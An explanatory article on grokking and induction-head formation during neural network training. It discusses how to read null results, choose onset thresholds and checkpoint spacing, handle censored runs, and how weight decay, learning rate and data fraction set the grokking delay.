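# When grokking and induction heads appear in training, and when their absence means anything

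## Abrupt transitions in training, and why a missing mechanism may only be late

Most of a neural network's abilities improve gradually during training, but some appear abruptly. A network can stay near chance on a task for thousands of training steps and then solve it within a short stretch, and the internal mechanism behind an ability can form just as suddenly. Two well-studied cases are grokking, in which a small network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly, and the formation of induction heads, components of language models that continue repeated text. The timing of these transitions varies widely, so researchers who find no such mechanism in a trained network may have looked before it formed.

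### The parts of a training run

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the loss (a measure of how wrong the answers are) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate scales these moves. Weight decay shrinks all weights by a small proportion at every step, which favours solutions with small weights. Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the training examples, and held-out accuracy is the share on examples kept out of training. A network has memorized if its training accuracy is high but its held-out accuracy is low, and it has generalized if both are high.

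A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, a public family of language models, to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Every run lasts 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then one every 1,000 steps. Each step covers slightly more than 2 million tokens (words and word fragments), so step 1,000 comes about 2 billion tokens into training.

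### Grokking in a network that adds

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and sums wrap around, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough that a researcher can train a model on some and test it on all the rest.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with a small transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the pairs, using all of those pairs at every step. By about step 1,400 the network had memorized them, with training accuracy near 100%, but accuracy on the held-out 70% was still low. Held-out accuracy showed no progress for thousands of steps, then climbed to nearly 100% around step 10,000.

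This is grokking, generalization to held-out data that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. The grokking delay is the number of steps between the two events, here somewhat under 9,000. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered and named the effect in *Grokking*. Their best-known run trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, and they turned off weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy took nearly a million to get there, with very little sign of generalization in the first 100,000.

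Nanda and colleagues worked out in unusual detail what the adding network had learned. They found a circuit, a set of parts that together carry out one computation, that uses Fourier components, which are waves of fixed frequency. The network represents each number *a* as a point on a circle, by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) with *w* = 2π*k*/113 for a whole number *k*. It then combines the points for *a* and *b* through the identity cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and its counterpart for the sine. The score for each candidate answer *c* is a sum of terms cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which peaks when *c* is the correct sum. One wave would not be enough, because some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 against 1 for the right one. At *k* = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves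 removes the near-tie. The network used five such frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues deleted those five from its output, performance fell to chance or worse, and when they deleted everything else, the loss fell by 70%.

### Induction heads in language models

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. At every position in a text, an attention head gives weight to some earlier positions and copies information from them. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", where induction heads make "sat" more likely.

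The computation normally takes two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies some information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head in the later layer attends to that position and raises the score of "sat". This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so Olsson and colleagues tested heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorized phrases can't help. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raised that token's score (copying).

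Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training for a large model. In the same window, the models became much better at using context, as measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This gap was under 0.15 nats (the unit of the loss) before the window and about 0.4 nats after it, where it stayed for the rest of training. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump. The timing evidence is coarser for the large models, which were measured at only 15 points in training.

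In Pythia's steps, that window runs from about step 1,200 to step 2,400, and only one saved checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls inside it. The conversion is rough because the models differ, but it fits earlier work, cited by van der Wal and colleagues, in which induction heads and several other circuits emerged in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens. Someone who opened only the checkpoint at step 512, about 1 billion tokens in, would probably find no induction heads, even though the model would soon develop them.

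Grokking and the formation of induction heads are related. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to predict repeated stretches in random sequences, a task that calls for induction heads. With fresh sequences at every step, training and held-out loss dropped sharply together as the heads formed. With only 512 training sequences, the same network memorized first and generalized later. Both versions had an abrupt transition, but the shortage of data added a period of memorization before it. This similarity is a limited guide to large models, which see far more data and mostly do not repeat it many times. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that nobody has yet shown that the numbers from grokking experiments carry over to large-scale language-model training.

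### Four readings of a null result

When a researcher tests a checkpoint for a mechanism and does not find it, the test may have missed it, or the mechanism may have formed earlier and faded. It may also never form in this setup, or it may not have formed yet. The null result is consistent with all four possibilities, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

A circuit can be developing while held-out performance shows little change. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the adding network's held-out loss barely moved, yet its Fourier circuit was already growing. Nanda and colleagues detected this growth by taking two measurements on saved checkpoints. When they removed the five key frequencies from the network's output, the loss on the *training* examples rose steadily over this period, so the network was coming to depend on the circuit even for answers it had memorized. When they kept only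 those frequencies, the loss began to fall well before the ordinary held-out loss did. Held-out accuracy at step 9,000 would have correctly shown that the network could not add new pairs, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the network had no circuit for addition.

The evidence that counts here is therefore a measurement of the mechanism itself, preferably one that disables the suspected parts and records what breaks. Such a measurement can also support a claim of absence. In a run without weight decay, the loss after removal of the frequencies did not rise, which suggests that there was no circuit. But Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to remove only because they had already analysed a finished network, and the frequencies differ from seed to seed. For a mechanism that no one has yet seen complete, researchers need another way to check that the test works, usually a positive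 control, which is a run where the mechanism does form and the same test finds it. A smooth loss curve is not evidence of absence because, as Barez and colleagues point out, most transitions are too small to show in the overall loss.

A mechanism that is missing at the end of training may have formed earlier and then disappeared. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers that gained the ability to learn from context and later lost it while the training loss was still falling. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) lists similar cases from other settings. Detecting such a case requires earlier checkpoints, saved close enough together to include at least one from when the mechanism was present.

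**The mechanism may never form in this setup.** The strongest support for this reading is a reason why it cannot form. In the standard example, one-layer transformers, Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form, because a single layer has no earlier head to mark each position with the token before it, as the two-step computation described above requires. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that for a one-layer transformer to solve the task on every input, the product of the number of heads, the width of the network's internal vectors and the bits of precision per number must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. Two layers can solve it with a constant number of heads, constant width and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

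In the proof, one imaginary person has a list of bits and another knows which bit is wanted. They write the list into the input so that the correct induction answer is the wanted bit. The list can affect this answer only through the heads' weighted averages, which amount to a message whose length is proportional to the product. A message shorter than the list cannot be enough to answer every possible question.

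A theorem of this kind rules out less than its title suggests. In a one-layer model with 4 heads, vectors of width 128 and 16-bit numbers, the product of these three figures is 8,192. That exceeds the 2,048 tokens of a Pythia context, so the model could solve the task without violating the bound. An experiment by Olsson and colleagues is better evidence about one-layer models of practical size. They changed the architecture so that each position could blend in information from the token before it, which provides what the earlier head would contribute, but within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired the sharp improvement in the use of context, and deeper models acquired it sooner. The changed model serves as a positive control and shows that the missing ingredient was information from the previous token at each position.

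Even a well-supported finding that something never appears in training applies only to the setup tested. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained with a modulus of 53 never generalized at the usual weight decay but grokked when it was five times higher.

The mechanism may not have appeared yet. This explanation is the hardest to exclude, because a run that ends too early looks the same as one that would never have succeeded. Power and colleagues limited most of their experiments to 100,000 steps. Within that limit, networks trained on the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 did not generalize, even with 95% of the table to learn from. The well-known division run had also barely generalized by step 100,000, though it did later. The two experiments differ in weight decay as well as in the operation, so the comparison does not show that longer training would have worked for the polynomial,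 only that 100,000 steps without generalization cannot rule it out.

The same caution applies to Nanda and colleagues' finding that their networks do not grok without weight decay or some substitute for it. The division run had no weight decay and grokked after nearly a million steps, 25 times the length of Nanda and colleagues' main runs. It also used small random batches, whose noise may partly substitute for weight decay, so the two results need not conflict. Nanda and colleagues' negative result holds for their setup and for as long as they trained.

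Training longer directly tests whether a missing mechanism is only late, and if the mechanism appears, the question is settled. If it doesn't appear, the result is informative only to the extent that the run continued past the expected onset for those settings. That expectation has to come from other runs rather than a single rule of thumb, because the delay varies widely. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations. Among those that grokked within the 150,000-step limit, the delay ranged from 100 steps to over 100,000.

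## Deciding what counts as formed, and dating it

An expected onset taken from other people's runs depends on the accuracy threshold they chose, the point from which they measured the delay, and how often they checked accuracy. These choices can change the reported delay by a factor of two even when the networks are identical.

### Thresholds for grokking

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained small networks on addition modulo 97. They dated memorization to the first step at which training accuracy reached 99%, and grokking to the first step at which held-out accuracy did. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, counted a run as grokked if its best held-out accuracy at any point reached 70%. Thresholds of 90% and 95% are also common.

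The size of the test set explains some of this variety. Ootani's addition task has only 100 possible pairs, so training on 80 leaves at most 20 for testing, and each counts for 5 percentage points. A 99% threshold would require a perfect score, while a 70% threshold requires 14 correct answers, compared with about two from guessing. Manir and Rupa had 7,527 held-out pairs, so their 99% threshold allows 75 errors. Their baseline run levelled off at about 99.35%, or 49 errors. A network that settled at 80 errors would have learned addition almost as well, but their threshold would not have counted it as having grokked.

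The table below gives invented figures for one run, dated by four thresholds.

| Threshold | Training accuracy passes it at step | Held-out accuracy passes it at step | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 400 | 8,000 | 7,600 |
| 90% | 700 | 9,000 | 8,300 |
| 95% | 900 | 10,500 | 9,600 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 17,000 | 15,000 |

One researcher might report the grokking time at 70%, which is 8,000 steps, and another the delay at 99%, which is 15,000. Their figures for the same network would differ by almost a factor of two, mostly because of the slow climb from 95% to 99%.

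The choice between grokking time and grokking delay often matters less. In most of Manir and Rupa's successful runs, memorization took 2,000 to 4,000 steps and generalization took tens of thousands, so the two figures are close. They differ substantially in Ootani's addition runs. At a favourable weight decay, held-out accuracy jumped between epochs 320 and 760, depending on the seed, but training accuracy had risen only shortly before. The grokking time was hundreds of epochs but the delay was short, so it is debatable whether this is grokking at all. For a claim of absence, grokking time is more useful because it shows how long a run has to be.

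Memorization time is still worth recording because it distinguishes networks that memorize but don't grok from networks that never memorize. Manir and Rupa trained a four-layer network with five seeds, and none of the runs grokked. They first suggest that the memorized solution was too entrenched for the network to escape within the training budget. Later, they say that weight decay at the same settings was too strong for the network to memorize. Their table gives no memorization time for these runs, which fits the later explanation. Longer training might help a network that has memorized, but there is less reason to expect it to help one that cannot fit its training data.

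### Steps, epochs and tokens

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Manir and Rupa used all their training pairs at every step, so each step was one epoch. Ootani used batches of 16, which makes an epoch 5 steps long with 80 training examples and 125 steps long with 2,000. A limit of 1,200 epochs therefore allows 6,000 steps with 80 examples and 150,000 with 2,000. If a researcher varies the amount of data but fixes the number of epochs, the networks with more data also train for more steps, which may explain some of their advantage.

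In language models, measuring training in steps rather than tokens can reverse a result. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on 1 billion tokens each and varied the batch size and the context size, which is the number of tokens in each training sequence. With a context of 1,024 tokens, induction heads emerged after about 3,200 steps at a batch size of 16 and about 810 steps at a batch size of 512, so the larger batch was four times faster in steps. But each of its steps covers 32 times as many tokens, so it was eight times slower in tokens, taking about 430 million compared with about 53 million for the smaller batch.

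Compute, the amount of arithmetic that training requires, grows roughly with the number of tokens times the number of weights. Two models of different sizes can therefore develop induction heads at the same token count but after very different amounts of compute. Reporting steps together with batch size, context size and model size lets readers convert between steps, tokens and compute.

### Measuring induction heads

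The prefix-matching score turns the first of Olsson and colleagues' two criteria for an induction head into a number. It is the average attention that a head gives to the right earlier token while the model reads the exact repeat of a sequence of *n* random tokens:

PS = (1/*n*) Σ α(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1), summed over *i* = *n* + 1, …, 2*n*

Here α(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention the head gives to position *j* when processing position *i*. With *n* = 50, position 51 holds the same token as position 1, so the head should attend to position 2. A score of 1 means all the attention goes to the correct position every time. Aoyama and colleagues took the highest score of any head in the model.

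In very short contexts, a head can score well by chance. With only four tokens to choose from, attention spread evenly gives 0.25. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention to find how high a score must be to be unlikely by chance (at the 1% level). The thresholds were 0.72 for a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 for 8 and 0.16 for 16. They concluded that their models with these contexts had formed no induction heads.

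The prefix-matching score measures only the attention pattern. Logit attribution measures the second criterion, copying. Aoyama and colleagues multiplied the head's output by the matrices that convert it into a score for each token, then compared the positive contribution to the correct token with the contributions to the other tokens in the test sequence. This measures the head's direct effect on the prediction but misses its effects through later layers.

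The two head-level scores, prefix matching and logit attribution, usually rise together, but not always. Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on artificial text, drawing each token without regard to the one before it, except for frequent repetitions they imposed. Some of these models scored low on prefix matching but high on logit attribution and on recall of repeated pairs. They could not explain this and suggest that a different mechanism may be responsible. If they had measured only prefix matching, they would have reported that these models could not do induction.

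Associative recall tests the whole model rather than a single head. Accuracy is the share of positions in the copied sequence where the model's top prediction is correct. Mean rank is the average place of the correct token when predictions are ordered from most to least likely. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the correct token can move from last place to second, which improves mean rank but leaves accuracy unchanged.

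This is why accuracy rises later than the other measures. A newly formed head may attend to the right position and push the correct token upwards, but accuracy stays low until that token ranks above every other token. According to regressions Aoyama and colleagues fitted to their runs, at a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, the onset in accuracy takes about three times as many steps as the onset in prefix matching. In their run with a batch size of 512, accuracy wrongly suggested that the model had failed to learn the task, although its mean rank had improved abruptly.

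### From a curve to a date

Any score a researcher chooses gives a curve over training, and the researcher needs a rule for getting a date from it. One common rule is to take the first point above a threshold, and another is to take the point where the curve is steepest. Aoyama and colleagues instead fitted three connected straight lines to the curve, one for the flat stretch near zero, one for the steep rise and one for the plateau. They placed the two points where the lines meet, called knots, to fit the data best, and took the first knot as the onset.

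Suppose a head's score stays at 0.02 for 40 million tokens, rises linearly to 0.82 at 90 million and then stays there. The fit dates the onset at 40 million tokens, when the rise begins, while a threshold of 0.5 dates it at 70 million.

The fit has the advantage of not depending on how high the curve eventually goes. Larger batches left Aoyama and colleagues' models with weaker induction heads at the end of training, and a fixed threshold would date weak heads late or miss them. But the fit will find a knot even in a curve that is only noise around zero, so the researcher must first establish that a head formed. Aoyama and colleagues therefore left out the three shortest contexts before fitting their law for predicting the onset.

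The first sign of change can come much earlier than a working circuit. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated, for a Pythia model with 14 million weights, how much giving one token more weight in training would change the loss on another. Among tokens that complete a repeated pair, this influence began to shift at around step 128, or 0.27 billion tokens, while other researchers saw circuits emerge in Pythia at 2 to 10 billion tokens. The two dates need not conflict, but a researcher who wants to know when a head should be detectable needs the later one.

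### Checkpoint spacing

No rule can date an onset more precisely than the checkpoint spacing allows. If a head is absent at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000, it formed between those steps, and the interval is the result to report. Accuracy measured during training has the same limit. Manir and Rupa report that their baseline run memorized at step 1,000 and grokked at 33,000 in one experiment, but give 2,000 and 34,000 in another. They do not explain the difference, but all the times in the second experiment are multiples of 2,000, so they probably checked accuracy only every 2,000 steps.

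Many public models have no checkpoints early enough to show when induction heads form. OLMo, an openly released family of language models, has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, but the first comes after 4 billion tokens, which Aoyama and colleagues judge is probably after the transition. An induction head in that checkpoint shows only that the head formed earlier. Aoyama and colleagues found Pythia to be the only available family with early enough checkpoints. Even Pythia's checkpoints were too far apart for Lee and colleagues to follow the details of the transition between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so they trained a small language model from scratch.

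For a new run, the best default is logarithmic spacing, where each checkpoint's step number is a fixed multiple of the previous one's. Onsets differ between settings by orders of magnitude, so a researcher rarely knows in advance where to look closely, and logarithmic spacing gives the same relative precision everywhere. Checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on locate any onset to within a factor of two, and 21 of them cover a million steps. With a ratio of 1.25, about 60 checkpoints narrow the interval to 25%. Saving every 1,000 steps would take 1,000 checkpoints over the same run and still could not distinguish an onset at step 50 from one at step 900.

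Spacing checkpoints by a constant ratio leaves wide gaps late in training, where a temporary mechanism could form and fade unseen. A smaller ratio reduces this risk. Saving the optimizer state and data order with each checkpoint also helps, because the researcher can later rerun an interesting interval and save the weights more often.

### Runs that end before the onset

A run is censored if it stops before the onset appears. If a network has not grokked after 400,000 steps, its grokking time is either more than 400,000 steps or undefined, because the network might never grok. Manir and Rupa leave such runs out of their mean delays and report how many there were. Leaving them out makes the average delay look shorter than it is, because they are the slowest runs.

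Five hypothetical runs have true delays of 20,000, 40,000, 60,000, 150,000 and 230,000 steps, with a mean of 100,000. If the researcher stops every run 100,000 steps after memorization, only three succeed, and their mean delay is 40,000. With a limit of 200,000, four succeed and the mean is 67,500. The reported delay grows by about two thirds only because the researcher waited longer. The median of all five runs is 60,000 under either limit, because calculating it requires knowing only that the censored runs are the slowest.

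The same problem affects a real comparison by Manir and Rupa, who trained a two-layer and an eight-layer network with five seeds each, for up to 400,000 steps.

| Network | Delays of the runs that grokked | Censored runs | Mean of successes | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 20,000; 26,000; 32,000; 210,000 | 1 | 72,000 | 32,000 |
| Eight layers | 24,000; 28,000; 48,000 | 2 | 33,333 | 48,000 |

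The eight-layer network is more than twice as fast as the shallower one by the mean of the successful runs, but slower by the median of all five runs. Five runs are too few to settle which network is faster. The deeper network's apparent advantage arises largely because the mean excludes its two failures but includes one very late success by the shallower network. Manir and Rupa list every seed, which makes this check possible.

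The median onset can be computed only if more than half of the runs reach the onset. Otherwise, the researcher knows only that the median exceeds the budget. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, makes fuller use of censored runs.

### Abruptness and the choice of metric

Ootani raises an objection from Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who argued that a sharp transition can be an artefact of a discontinuous metric rather than a property of the model. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5, independently of the others, answers correctly 3% of the time. With a probability of 0.8 per token, it answers correctly 33% of the time, and with 0.95, 77%. Steady improvement on single tokens can therefore look like a sudden new ability when researchers score only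 whole answers.

Ootani responded by counting the results again at thresholds of 60%, 70% and 80%. In one experiment, the share of runs that grokked at four increasing levels of weight decay was 20%, 27%, 90% and 0% with the 70% threshold, and 20%, 17%, 70% and 0% with the 80% threshold. The share peaked at the third level in both cases, though the peak was lower with the 80% threshold. Another result was more sensitive to the threshold. When Ootani repeated 100 runs on a different type of processor with the same seeds, 19 changed between success and failure at the 70% threshold, and the number ranged from 8 to 23 across the three thresholds. The overall success rate did not differ detectably between the processors at any threshold.

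Recounting shows whether a conclusion depends on the cutoff, but all three cutoffs apply to accuracy, so it cannot show that the underlying change was abrupt. Continuous measures are better evidence of that. In Ootani's runs, the held-out loss also stayed at its chance level for hundreds of epochs and then fell sharply, and in Aoyama and colleagues' models, the prefix-matching score, which has no cutoff, rose abruptly too. The objection is stronger against inferring from flat accuracy that a mechanism is absent, which would have been wrong for Nanda and colleagues' adding network.

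Researchers can date an onset even when the change is gradual, but the date then depends heavily on the threshold. They can show how much by reporting the onset at several thresholds. If held-out accuracy passes 70% at step 9,000 and 95% at step 9,400, the choice of threshold hardly matters. If accuracy doesn't pass 95% until step 30,000, a single date would mislead, so the result should include the whole range.

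## How weight decay, learning rate and data fraction move grokking

Once a network has memorized its training examples, the gradient of the training loss is very small, and weight decay causes most of the remaining change in the weights. In small networks that learn arithmetic, the solution that generalizes usually has smaller weights than the one that memorizes. The grokking delay is then roughly the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights to the size of the generalizing solution.

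### The weight-decay clock

Let η be the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The norm *N* of a network is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Suppose it is *N*₀ at memorization, and the network generalizes once it has fallen to *N*₁. With no gradient left, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, and the delay follows in three lines:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀(1 − ηλ)^*t* ≈ *N*₀e^(−ηλ*t*)

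*N*₀e^(−ηλ*t*) = *N*₁

*t* = ln(*N*₀/*N*₁) / (ηλ)

Halving the learning rate or the weight decay therefore doubles the delay. The weight norms matter much less, because the delay depends on them only logarithmically. At ηλ = 0.001, a network that starts with weights twice as large needs only 693 more steps.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, tested this estimate on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97 from half the table. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the squared norm was about 3,900 at memorization and about 300 after grokking, so the norm fell by a factor of 3.6. The formula then gives a delay of 1,280 steps. The measured delay averaged 1,000 steps over ten seeds.

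The match is partly luck, because these networks used AdamW, which breaks the assumption behind the first line. AdamW, a common optimizer, applies weight decay separately and scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the steps stay fairly large even when the gradients are tiny. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in a second preprint, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, that under AdamW the squared norm of one-layer transformers fell at 0.24 times the expected rate. The factor ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37 in other architectures.

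The first preprint, from March, reports the opposite, that AdamW shrinks the weights 41% faster than expected. Much of the conflict arises because the March preprint compares the shrinkage of the squared norm with ηλ per step, the expected rate for the norm itself. The squared norm should shrink twice as fast, at 2ηλ. Measured against 2ηλ, the March rate is 0.7 times the expected one, so AdamW is slower than expected in both preprints. The fits also differ. The March fit allows the squared norm to level off above zero, while the fit in the second preprint, from May, does not and so understates the rate.

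The clock predicts the delay well when it includes a correction factor measured for the architecture. In May, Truong and colleagues took the factor and the threshold norm from a single setting. They then used the norm at memorization to predict the delay in 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The delays varied up to 41-fold, and the average error was 17.7%, about as small as the variation between seeds allows. When they changed the modulus to 53, the average error rose to 67%. Both preprints come from the same small group.

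### A proof for linear models

Grokking can occur even in a linear model with two weights. Suppose the model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the correct answer is always 0, and the only training example is (1, 0). The training error depends only on *w*₁, so its gradient never changes *w*₂. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.001, *w*₁ falls from 1 to 0.01 in 44 steps. *w*₂ shrinks only through weight decay and takes about 46,000 steps to fall as far. In between, the model fits its training example but gives wrong answers for inputs such as (0, 1).

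Xu, Vardi and Safran proved in *To Grok Grokking* (ICML 2026) that this happens in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. Their model has more weights (*m*) than training examples (*n*), so many combinations of weights can change without affecting the training predictions. Gradient descent quickly corrects the combinations that the examples constrain. The rest keep their random initial values until weight decay shrinks them toward zero.

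For normally distributed inputs, they bound the last step *t*₁ at which the training error is still above ε, and the first step *t*₂ at which the error on new data is below ε:

*t*₁ ≤ *n* ln(14*m*ν²/ε) / (2η*s*)

*t*₂ ≥ ln((*m* − *n*)ν²/(8*m*ε)) / (2.02ηλ)

Here ν² is the variance of the initial weights, and *s* measures how strongly the training inputs constrain the least constrained combination of weights, ignoring combinations they don't constrain at all. Weight decay appears only in the second bound, so reducing it can make the delay arbitrarily long. Xu and colleagues ran their experiments with 100 examples, 1,000 weights, a learning rate of 1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and an ε of 0.01. For these settings, the bounds imply that the model must have fitted its training data by about step 1,500, using the standard large-sample value for *s*, and cannot generalize before about step 12,000.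 The measured times changed with each setting as predicted.

The proof covers a limited kind of generalization, though. In these experiments, the correct function's values are so close to 0 that a model that always answered 0 would have an average squared error of 0.001 on new data, well under the threshold of 0.01. The model only has to lose its random initial weights to pass. A network that groks modular addition also has to build a circuit, and the bounds don't include the time this takes.

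In this theory, the amount of data has little effect on *t*₂, the step at which the model generalizes. With fewer examples, the model fits them sooner, so the delay before it generalizes is longer. The proof that the model eventually generalizes also requires a minimum number of examples, which quadruples when the permitted error is halved.

### Momentum and the two kinds of weight decay

Many optimizers use momentum, which adds a fixed share β of the previous step to each new one. A constant push builds up to 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β) times its original strength. Whether this speeds up grokking depends on how the optimizer applies weight decay. Momentum amplifies weight decay along with the gradient if the decay is part of the loss ("coupled"), but amplifies only the gradient if the optimizer shrinks the weights in a separate operation ("decoupled").

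In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived that for linear models with weak weight decay, the grokking delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) with coupled decay and to 1/(ηλ) with decoupled decay. At the common setting β = 0.9, coupled decay is ten times faster. In a simulated model with β = 0.95, the relevant weights shrank by 0.21% per step with coupled decay and by 0.01% with decoupled decay.

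Kim also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 17, with coupled decay and initial weights five times the usual size. The network fitted the training data after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500. Across 27 combinations of learning rate (η), weight decay (λ) and momentum (β), the time to reach 90% grew in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted exponent of 1.01 among the runs that reached it. This is good evidence that the same timescale applies beyond linear models. But all 27 runs shared one seed, and Kim tested the difference between coupled and decoupled decay only in the linear model.

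A weight decay value taken from another paper is not enough to predict the grokking delay, because the same value can give delays that differ by a factor of ten depending on how the optimizer applies it. In PyTorch, the standard SGD optimizer uses coupled decay, while AdamW uses decoupled decay.

### Whether the norm is the cause

In the clock account, the weight norm determines when a network generalizes. Critics argue that the norm only falls alongside the change that causes generalization. Some of their evidence comes from researchers who use the clock account.

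Multiplying all the weights by 0.9 reduces their norm but doesn't change their direction, meaning the proportions between them. If the norm determined when grokking happens, doing this at memorization should bring grokking forward by about 420 steps, using the May preprint's constants and ηλ = 0.001. Truong and colleagues tried this in three runs, and grokking came a median of 80 steps later. The 95% interval, from 353 steps earlier to 419 later, just excludes the predicted change, but three runs are too few to rely on.

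They also measured how far the weights had turned from their direction at memorization. Runs generalized when the angle reached about 47 degrees. When they froze the norm or switched off weight decay at memorization, none of six runs grokked, and the weights turned by only about 12 degrees. They concluded that the weights must both shrink and turn for a network to grok. The norm approached its final value about four times as fast as the direction did, so the slower turning probably delayed grokking in these networks. A norm that has stopped falling is therefore poor evidence that a network won't grok later.

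Kim's analysis suggests why the total norm is a crude measure. Some directions in weight space affect no predictions, and others affect only predictions on new data. The weights shrink at the same rate along both, but only the second kind matters for generalization. In Kim's simulated model, 40 of the 60 directions affected no predictions and 12 affected only predictions on new data. Two such models could have the same norm but be at very different distances from generalizing.

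Kataria tracked the norm in 14 runs with a clear delay. In all of them, it fell between memorization and grokking, to a median of 0.42 times its starting value, but its size at memorization had no detectable relation to the grokking time (rank correlation 0.06). The main text's claim that runs whose norm fell faster grokked sooner should not count as a finding, because an appendix lists it as a prediction still to be tested.

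Xu and colleagues cite Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues (2025), who studied penalties in general and found a slow second phase whose length is proportional to 1/(ηλ). This implies that the penalty need not be on the squared weights. They also cite Gromov (2023), who observed grokking on modular arithmetic without any penalty, as Power and colleagues did in their division run. The 1/(ηλ) scaling can't account for these cases, because it gives an infinite delay at λ = 0.

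The norm account works best when a network has clearly memorized with large weights and explicit weight decay then shrinks them. It also correctly predicts one kind of case where there is no delay. Truong and colleagues trained 15 networks on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few particular bits, three in this case, contain an odd or even number of ones. The norm was larger at the end of training than at memorization, so there was no drop in norm to wait for, and none of the networks showed a delay. The norm is useful for predicting a delay in setups like these, but it doesn't fully explain why a network generalizes.

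### A sweep of 384 configurations

Kataria's 384 configurations show how much the settings matter when several change at once. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with two hidden layers and no attention. Kataria trained half on addition modulo 113 and half on division modulo 97, using AdamW and all the training examples at every step. Kataria trained one network for every combination of the following values.

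| Setting | Values | Exponent | Change in grokking time when the setting doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fraction | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.97 | −2.04 ± 0.12 | divided by 4.1 |
| Weight decay | 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 | −0.64 ± 0.05 | divided by 1.6 |
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | −0.50 ± 0.04 | divided by 1.4 |
| Width | 128, 256, 512 | −0.27 ± 0.10 | divided by 1.2 |

The exponents come from a power law in which grokking time is proportional to each setting raised to a fixed power. Data fraction has by far the largest exponent, and width has the smallest. Doubling the width reduces the number of steps by 17% but makes each step use about four times as much compute, so total compute more than triples.

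Lowering the data fraction from 0.97 to 0.3 multiplies the grokking time by 11, lowering the weight decay from 3 to 0.1 multiplies it by 8.8, and lowering the learning rate from 0.03 to 0.001 multiplies it by 5.5. If these effects multiply, the three changes together slow grokking by a factor of about 530. A network that groks after 300 steps at the fastest of these settings would then need about 159,000 steps at the slowest. Kataria stopped every run at 150,000 steps and would have recorded that network as a failure.

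The settings interact, so their effects do not simply multiply. Adding interaction terms raised the share of variance explained from 73% to 82%. Weight decay matters less when data is plentiful, so the two can partly substitute for each other. The fitted coefficients imply that learning rate also matters less when data is plentiful. Kataria's text describes that interaction the other way round, but the positive coefficient means that a higher learning rate saves less time as the data fraction rises.

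The exponents probably also understate the true effects, because Kataria fitted the power law only to the 297 of 384 runs that grokked. Of the rest, 28 became unstable and 59 reached the limit without grokking. The excluded runs are mostly those with the longest grokking times, so leaving them out flattens the fitted slopes. A survival model that included the 59 gave the same direction for every effect, but Kataria does not report its exponents.

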